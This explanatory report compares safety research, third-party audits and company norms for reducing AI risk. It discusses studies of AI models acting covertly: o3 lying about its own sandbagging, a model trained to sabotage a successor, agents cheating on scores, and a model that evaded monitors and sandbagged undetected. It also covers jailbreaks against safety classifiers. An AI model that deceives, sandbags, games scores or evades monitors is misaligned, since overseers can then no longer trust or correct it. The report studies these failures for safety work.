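# Technical research, third-party audits and internal norms as ways to reduce AI risk: how they compare

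## The three approaches and how their effects can be compared

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can reduce the risks of those models in three broad ways. The first is technical safety research, which develops methods to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse, or become easier to understand and test. The second is third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against evidence, some of it not public. The third is internal norms, which include the company's written safety rules and the habits, incentives and freedom to object that determine whether staff follow them. The risks considered here range from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to AI systems that escape human control.

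A restaurant kitchen uses all three approaches to keep food safe. A refrigerator that holds a steady temperature is a product of technical research. The hygiene inspector who checks its temperature is a third-party auditor. The internal norm is the understanding that a junior cook may throw out a doubtful tray of chicken on a busy Saturday without asking the chef. None of these is enough alone. The inspector comes only once or twice a year, and even the best refrigerator can't protect chicken left on the counter.

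Deciding where to put money and attention became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions multiple high-profile hacking incidents by AI agents that year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not suffice unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but the admission that research is not enough is more credible in a document meant to win support for safety research.

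### One dangerous model, from training to release

Technical research changes the model or its safeguards, a third-party audit changes what other people know, and internal norms change what the company decides. Suppose a company trains a model with two faults that nobody has noticed. The model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it tends to hide what it has done whenever the truth would lower its score.

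The trouble starts in training, when developers optimise a model for a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that such targets often capture only part of what the developers want. Researchers discuss this gap as a problem of alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. They can filter the training data, which in recent work has kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, or change the training so that it doesn't reward concealment. Auditors could review the data and the training plan before the run, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists such reviews as a separate kind of audit. But companies usually limit what they disclose about training data, so outsiders know little at this stage. A company's internal norms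 determine whether the run starts and whether anyone listens to an engineer who finds something odd in the logs.

Next the company runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask for help with a pathogen, or set a task where cheating is the easy way to a high score. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, stresses that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The imagined model is even harder to test if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is in a test, because it may then behave well only during tests. Evaluation awareness is already a practical problem. Apollo Research, which audits AI models for deception, found so much of it in Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

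One method from technical research is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If the model writes down a plan to hide a mistake, a monitor can catch it, but only while the text stays readable and reflects the model's actual reasoning.

An outside tester at this stage changes who knows about the fault, not the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed. The company still has to decide how to respond, and the danger to the public depends greatly on whether it escalates the finding and works on the cause or plays it down because of other priorities.

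Before a model is released, staff may use it for coding and experiments, sometimes with broader permissions than the public product will have. Outsiders can observe very little of this, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even a model that is never released can cause harm. Technical research provides sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach, and software that monitors the agent's actions. Internal norms determine who grants permissions and who responds to alerts. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so the people in charge may struggle to verify that the supervision works.

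At release the company can add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. This does not remove the pathogen knowledge from the original model. The company's frontier safety policy, a published set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, typically determines whether it must add a classifier. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, counts twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. The core of these policies is an if-then commitment. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires security controls and safeguards for a model with "High" capability. If a model has "Critical" capability, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

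The company may also publish a risk report, which uses evidence to argue how much risk its models pose. Auditors can then test the argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review gave readers a second opinion and Anthropic a reason to re-examine its threshold, but did not itself make the models safer.

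### What has to happen for each approach to work

A safety method reduces risk only if a company adopts it and keeps using it. This takes time and computing power, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

An audit depends even more on other people. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing advanced AI requires standards for what counts as safe enough, incentives to meet them, and evidence that companies do. Audits supply the evidence. An auditor has nothing firm to check against if no standard exists, and the company can ignore a bad result that carries no consequences. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, similarly concludes that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's backing.

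Apollo also describes indirect benefits of audits. A company that expects an audit may grow more careful before the auditor arrives. Reliable tests would also let developers attempt alignment many times instead of having to succeed at the first attempt, because the tests would catch a failed attempt before it did damage. But Apollo warns that audits could create false confidence, that companies could use them for show, and that developers could tune a model to pass them. These are the expectations of an organisation that earns its income from auditing, and evidence is needed to show whether they hold.

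Norms depend on the people who have to apply them, so a company can have an excellent policy and poor norms. A written threshold helps only if the person who sees a model cross it will report it and the person who receives the report has the authority to stop the launch. This is why the International AI Safety Report names leadership commitment and incentives as part of how risk policies operate in practice.

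### Testing a model and auditing a company

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (a mock attack to find weaknesses) loosely. For *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen's team reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts and found the same word used for dramatically different activities. Bogen fears laws that require assessments that sound rigorous but find nothing. Even careful sources define "audit" differently. The International AI Safety Report counts a company's review of itself, while Brundage and colleagues say a frontier AI audit requires a third party with deep access to non-public information. The narrower meaning is the useful one here because the comparison is about independence.

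By that definition, an evaluation is one kind of evidence that an audit may use, and a sound evaluation can still mislead people about the company. Suppose an outside team tests the public version of the imagined model and correctly finds that it refuses every question about pathogens. Engineers may still be running a version without the classifier inside the company, or someone may loosen the filter a week after the test. Thieves may copy the model from a poorly guarded server and use it with no filter. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people take a true statement about one part for a statement about the whole. An evaluation can also make a company look riskier than it is, since strong controls can keep a model with alarming abilities fairly safe.

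They therefore want auditors to examine governance and computing hardware as well as models, and they propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second level takes months or longer and includes interviews with staff across the company. Only the two highest levels would address deliberate deception by the company, and neither is feasible yet. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments, so it is unsurprising that they call for more and deeper audits, but this does not undermine their distinction between examining part of a company and examining all of it.

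### Five questions for every case

The effects of the three approaches are measured in different units. A study of a training method can report how often a model misbehaved before and after the training. For an audit, the natural measure is the share of real faults that auditors found, or the share of their findings that led to a change. For norms, it is the share of promises that the company kept. Nobody can put these measures on one scale, but we can compare whether each approach produced a large change relative to its own starting point and whether that change lasted.

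Comparing measures requires knowing which risks each one covers. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures such as model theft, and harms arising from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. A classifier that screens for weapons questions covers some misuse but not model theft. Most frontier safety policies are also narrow, concentrating on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour.

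The three approaches differ in how visible their failures are. Some technical safeguards fail openly. The Singapore Consensus reports that participants in a 2025 competition found over 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products. An audit that missed something looks the same from outside as one that had nothing to report. A rule that staff have quietly stopped following is even harder to notice, unless somebody speaks up. Brundage points out that the better the law and the company protect whistleblowers, the more their silence counts as evidence that nothing is badly wrong.

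METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic's models were changing throughout. A company can write an internal rule much faster, but it can also rewrite the rule. The Singapore Consensus notes that some companies revised their safety policies when models had crossed the earlier thresholds.

The three approaches can be compared by how much they depend on a company's goodwill. Audits have mostly depended on it, because outside evaluators rely on companies for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but did not use it to stop or cut the text. It did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence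 that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying that the details would help others to go faster. Bogen sees a general trade-off, in that assessors with no ties to a company are free to criticise it but often cannot get access to its systems. Research findings depend less on goodwill once they are public, though their use still depends on it. Internal norms depend on goodwill almost entirely, except where a law turns them into duties.

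### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

Disasters are too rare for us to compare the three approaches by counting how many happen with and without each one. In an invented example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year without a certain safeguard, and half that chance with it. The chance that ten such companies all go ten years without a catastrophe is about 37 per cent (0.99^100) if they lack the safeguard and about 61 per cent (0.995^100) if they have it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard works, even though it halves the risk. Detecting a difference of this size by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of finding it, at the 5 per cent significance level) would require about 4,700 company-years of data in each group. The twelve companies with safety policies in 2025, split into two groups of six,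 would take nearly eight hundred years to provide that much data.

So researchers measure proxies: the rate of bad behaviour in a test, the number of faults found, the commitments met. These proxies sometimes track real harm badly. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

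This problem affects internal norms most, because their wording is the easiest thing to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies, and eight got 10 per cent or less for risk culture. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, got 50 per cent, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". Although a low score shows that a company has committed itself to little, readers can learn hardly anything from a high score about what happens at the company when a test result threatens a launch date.

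Companies also tend to adopt several safety measures at once. Anthropic publishes a safety policy and risk reports, carries out alignment research and has let METR examine internal data. If its models caused fewer accidents than a rival's, nobody could tell which of these measures was responsible, or whether the cause was the kind of staff who wanted all of them. The bias can also make safety measures look less effective than they are. The most capable models attract the most auditors and pose the greatest dangers, and a company where people report problems freely will record more incidents than one where they don't.

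Finally, there is no record of the accidents that safety work prevents. The closest evidence is a fault that testers found and developers fixed, as in the British and American pre-release tests, but no one can tell whether the fault would have hurt anybody. Deterrence leaves even less evidence. If a team dropped a reckless plan because it expected an audit, the auditor would never hear of it. The International AI Safety Report says that evidence on whether risk management works in the real world remains limited, in particular because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

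Better reporting would help researchers learn from the accidents that do occur. Beyond that, they have to create situations in which they know the right answer or control the cause. They can plant a fault in a model and see which auditors find it, or assign auditors to firms at random. They can also look at nuclear power and aviation, which have had enough accidents to study. These methods give firmer conclusions about cause and effect, but none of them involves a dangerous model at a company in a hurry.

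## Training models not to act covertly: the OpenAI and Apollo Research study

The safety of a whole company is hard to measure, but researchers can test a single model before and after changing its training. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research did this to find out whether training could stop models from deceiving the people they work for.

OpenAI and Apollo Research were worried about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains why it is unusually hard to check whether training against scheming has worked. A model that has stopped scheming gives the same test results as one that has learned to hide it better, much as a student punished for cheating may only become more careful not to get caught.

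Current models don't follow long-term secret plans, so the researchers looked for simpler covert actions, which they defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". In one test they showed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a record of itself sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on an earlier test. They asked it to judge whether it had sandbagged, and implied that nobody was monitoring its chain of thought. In its reasoning, o3 recognised the sandbagging at once and noted that it could lie. It then reported that it had not sandbagged. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also describes covert behaviour in models from Google, Anthropic and xAI.

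### Teaching the models written principles

The researchers wrote at most a page of principles for the models. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Under the others, a model that is unsure whether something breaks this rule should assume that it does, and a model that can't comply should refuse the task and alert someone. A model also can't excuse breaking the rule by arguing that the end justifies the means.

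To teach these principles, the researchers used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that trains a model to reason from written rules before it acts. Hobbhahn (2025), a co-author of the study, describes the steps in his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The team started with the versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini that customers were already using. They gave the models tasks together with the principles, and kept only the attempts in which a model acted honestly and cited the principles in its reasoning. They then trained the models to reproduce those attempts without being shown the principles.

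The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and gets a reward for good results. The team scored only the models' actions, not their reasoning. A model rewarded for innocent-looking thoughts may learn to write them no matter what it is doing.

The training covered only one kind of conflict, in which the model couldn't finish a task without breaking a rule that came with it. The right response was to refuse and report the conflict. A model could pass all of these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that had an honest solution.

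The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built by different methods. Some gave the model a chance to sabotage work or to exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The instructions never told the model to deceive anyone.

A model can mislead people by accident, so the team read the reasoning behind every flagged action and counted only cases in which the model had clearly written that it intended to deceive. According to Hobbhahn, this took about six people several days, and a looser count would have roughly doubled all the rates. Apollo could do this work only because OpenAI gave it access to the models' hidden reasoning throughout the project.

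### What changed after the training

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chats modelled on real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times less common in situations quite unlike those the models had trained on. That is a very large effect for machine learning. Hobbhahn said that during his PhD, even a 30 per cent reduction on unfamiliar tests would have been a crazy result.

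In chats modelled on real use, deception fell by only about half. These chats come from OpenAI's own test of everyday dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI measured this reduction by a different method, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and the company says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. But this test is the closest to what users encounter, and about one in seven of its chats still contained deception after the training.

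When the model still acted covertly on the main tests, it sometimes reasoned as if the principles didn't exist. At other times it cited the rule against lying and then lied. In very rare cases it made up a principle, at one point writing that the first rule required it to lie.

The team also tested the anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that it had first trained to want to sabotage a future model called GPT-5 and to keep this secret. Afterwards, the model sabotaged GPT-5 less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In one case it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. Testers who pushed hard could still find secret sabotage. The researchers had also chosen an easier version of the problem, because they did nothing to make the model resist retraining.

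Companies usually keep training a model after making it safer, so the researchers tested how well the effect lasted. They trained the improved o4-mini further on coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert action rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7. The model also cited the principles less often, in 66 per cent of cases instead of 82, and treated them slightly more like suggestions.

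### Honest models or good test-takers

The main doubt about these results is evaluation awareness. The training may only have taught the models to behave well when they notice that their honesty is being tested, which would not help users. The last two rows of the table show that both models more often mentioned being tested after the training, which gives some reason to worry.

Counting such remarks doesn't show whether they affect behaviour, so the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed o3's remarks about being in a test and let it continue, the rate of covert action rose from 13 to 24 per cent, by Hobbhahn's figures. (The transcript of his talk labels these numbers as evaluation awareness, but the context makes clear that he meant covert action.) When they added such remarks to reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24 to 18 per cent. Believing it was in a test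 therefore made o3 act covertly less often.

The rise in mentions of testing probably can't explain the whole fall in covert actions. In o3, mentions of testing rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if the model would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those extra cases, they would account for only about a sixth of the fall. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 55 per cent of the fall.

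This calculation misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. But the editing experiment suggests that awareness at most halves covert action. If unwritten awareness had the same effect, recognising every test would have cut o3's rate of covert action from 13 per cent to about 7 per cent, whereas the rate actually fell to 0.4 per cent. The study cannot rule out that the training strengthened the effect of awareness, by teaching the model to be honest whenever it suspected a test. It is reasonable to conclude that the training made the models more honest, but that the benefit in real use is a good deal smaller than the thirtyfold reduction measured in tests.

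Apollo Research called the method insufficient for future models. One reason was a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to make a model more capable. Between an early and a late stage of that run, the share of answers that mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Ordinary capability training was therefore making models harder to test, and much faster than the anti-scheming training did.

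### How well newer models recognise tests

The trend continued with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released soon after the study. The model mentioned being tested in 54 per cent of cases on Apollo's strictest measure, and Hobbhahn said he no longer knew how to interpret its results.

Models differ in how readily they mention a test, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether models can recognise one when asked. They showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means that, given one record from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and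 Google did better than the older ones.

Written remarks probably understate this ability. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and found in each a pattern of activity that separated test questions from ordinary chat fairly well. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no hint of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would. This pattern may partly reflect differences in wording between test questions and chat, so it doesn't prove that a model has concluded anything about being tested. But the results do show that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of one.

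A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. This conflicts with the editing experiment on o3. The effect of awareness may vary between models and tasks. If so, testers need to measure it each time instead of assuming that it has invalidated a result or made no difference.

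Apollo has since tried to measure the motive directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on invented documents that changed what they believed a grader would reward. A model that seeks the grader's approval should then change its behaviour, while one that pursues the intended goal should not. The study found that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their commercial models makes those models seek the grader's approval more. This fits the suspicion that some of the recent drop in visible misbehaviour comes from models learning what graders reward.

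Good test results have already given a developer false reassurance. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause, so it is unclear whether evaluation awareness contributed.

### Handing the research to AI agents

The anti-scheming study took a lot of skilled human labour. Anthropic has tested whether AI systems can do similar work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, one at a time, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

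Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. It then saw the score and tried again, repeating this for up to two days. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

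The agents made progress on all ten problems. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method and between them covered seven of the problems. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the proposals of six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The researchers who ran the comparison acknowledge that it is unfair to the humans. The agents could learn from each score, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. When Anthropic compared the agents' best method for deception with the best human proposal instead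 of the average one, the agents' lead shrank to 20 per cent.

In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of simulated conversations, against 72 per cent for the released version. If this result holds up, alignment training could become much cheaper. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the researchers did not test whether any of their gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI and Apollo ran such a test and found that their own gains weakened somewhat.

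This approach also works only for faults that someone already knows how to measure. Without a benchmark for deception, the agents would have had no score to improve. They also needed supervision, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

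### Safety progress or just better models

A longstanding objection to research of this kind is that much of what companies present as safety progress is ordinary capability progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ranked 26 chat models by general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether the same models scored highest on safety benchmarks.

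Scores on safety tests often rose with capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could raise its score on either by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as safety work. But more capable models didn't seem to behave better, even though they knew more about what is right. The correlation for sycophancy was minus 67 per cent, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter users more. They also tended to do worse on a set of text adventures that measures harmful and power-seeking choices.

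The objection has little force against the anti-scheming study, which compared each model with itself. Extra coding practice made o4-mini slightly more deceptive, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability reduced deception. The objection is also a weak explanation for the automated researchers' results. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the trained models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, in five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but together they give little reason to think the models became safer by becoming more capable. The training may also have made the models less useful, though the study was too small to measure this properly.

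The objection still applies to comparisons between a new model and its predecessor, because the company has usually changed both the model's capability and its safety training. A more capable model may also be better at recognising the tests, which can make it look safer.

### When the reasoning gets harder to read

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought has become less useful for monitoring, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

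When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text. But the system card, the technical report that OpenAI published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

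This weakens the methods that made the anti-scheming study convincing. The study confirmed deception by reading the model's reasoning, counted mentions of testing in the same text, and edited that text to test how those mentions affected the model's behavior. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, these methods will find less deception and fewer mentions of testing, even if its conduct stays the same. For the same reason, Astra's lower number of flags would be less reassuring if the monitor that raised them relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

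The decline did not surprise the company. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had put their names to a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Part of the concern in September was about Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about the effect on Astra than about the precedent, since rivals might take the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

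## Safety classifiers against weapons misuse: measured protection and an eleven-month gap

Safety classifiers, which screen what passes between the user and the main model, work even if that model is dishonest or its reasoning is unreadable. AI companies now rely on them for major releases. For example, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 but has broader classifier coverage. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 for invited organisations.

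The classifiers discussed here mostly guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of allowing explanations of high-school chemistry and blocking help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories matter because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

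The team then generated example questions and answers for each category with a language model that had not been trained to refuse. They translated and reworded the examples, added versions that imitated known tricks, and mixed in harmless material from contractors. They trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises too high, the system stops the answer mid-sentence.

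To change what a classifier blocks, the company edits the rules, produces new examples and retrains the classifier. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, whose biology classifier was blocking too many harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, described benign uses in more detail, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful content. Research can make a classifier follow its rules more accurately, but the company has to decide how much inconvenience to biologists it will accept for a given reduction in risk.

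### Testing the filters

Attackers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong, so a single answer is of limited use.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some participants did extract part of the harmful information. The prototype also refused harmless requests much more often than later versions did.

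The second test tried a more practical version of the classifiers against kinds of automated attack that had been held back from their training. The model refused over 95 per cent of these attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them. On real traffic, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

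These effects are large, but they come from two different filters. Anthropic had shown that a strict filter could withstand attacks from hundreds of motivated people and that a milder one was practical to use, but not that one filter could do both.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found four universal jailbreaks in a practical version of the two-filter system. The attackers estimated that each took 27 hours on average. One weakness was that the output filter judged an answer without seeing the question, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together. They also tried a two-stage system that uses less compute, in which a small exchange classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one.

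| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

A weakness counted as serious if one attack got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight questions. The newer systems had half the old one's rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no stronger than the separate filters, chance would produce a result this favourable about 25 per cent of the time. Pooling the two newer systems reduces this to about 8 per cent. The improvement is plausible but not firmly established by these counts. The team also changed the questions and the rewards for the two-stage test.

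An attacker who gets past a filter may also get worse advice than the model could normally give. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two of the attacks that had worked on the older filters. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer attacker could lose less accuracy.

The final system used much less computation. Its first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers the main model already computes while generating text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. During training, the team averaged the scores over several consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

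This system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, which had used about 50 per cent more than the separate filters. When the team ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000. In 1,700 hours of attacks, people found no universal jailbreak. This time the same filter both had a low rate of false alarms and resisted human attackers, which makes the evidence much better than in 2025.

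Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours rules out, at 95% confidence, a discovery rate above about one per 570 hours, if future attackers are like the ones tested. The average flag rate can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. If one request in a hundred concerns biology and all the flags fall on those requests, a biologist would have one in every 20 biology requests flagged.

The bigger doubt is whether future attackers will resemble the people in the tests. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, which nobody in the programme had managed. This took the experts substantial effort and automated tools.

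### What outside experts found in GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute has experts of this kind. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from Anthropic's account that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. The institute's work on an OpenAI model in April 2026 showed how useful such testing can be, but also that the testers have little power.

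The test was of GPT-5.5 and concerned cyberattacks, not biology. OpenAI's cyber safeguards also work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model decides which answers to block. This decision is difficult because a security team looking for weaknesses in its own network asks much the same questions as an attacker. OpenAI therefore gives vetted defenders access to abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

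OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. The institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

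OpenAI did have other evidence from separate campaigns with external testers. It reports that the final configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak from those campaigns. On biology, experts in similar campaigns could get past the model's own training, but the classifier caught the most serious cases. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities those testers had found, but much weaker evidence about how long the institute's experts would have needed to find a new one.

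Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article accepts that the updated safeguards may have worked, and that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts adds protection. It objects that OpenAI made the final decision and had no duty to listen to the evaluators. This criticism seems fair. The original attack took six hours to develop, so a proper retest would have been worth the small effort to learn whether the repair held.

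These six hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1,700 to measure the filters' relative strength, because the two tests covered different subjects, used different standards of success, and probably involved attackers of different skill. But the institute's result does show that many hours of testing in a bounty programme can be a poor guide to what a few specialists could do in a day.

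### Eleven months without the filters

A strong classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens before the text stopped. Sharma and colleagues took this as a reason to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

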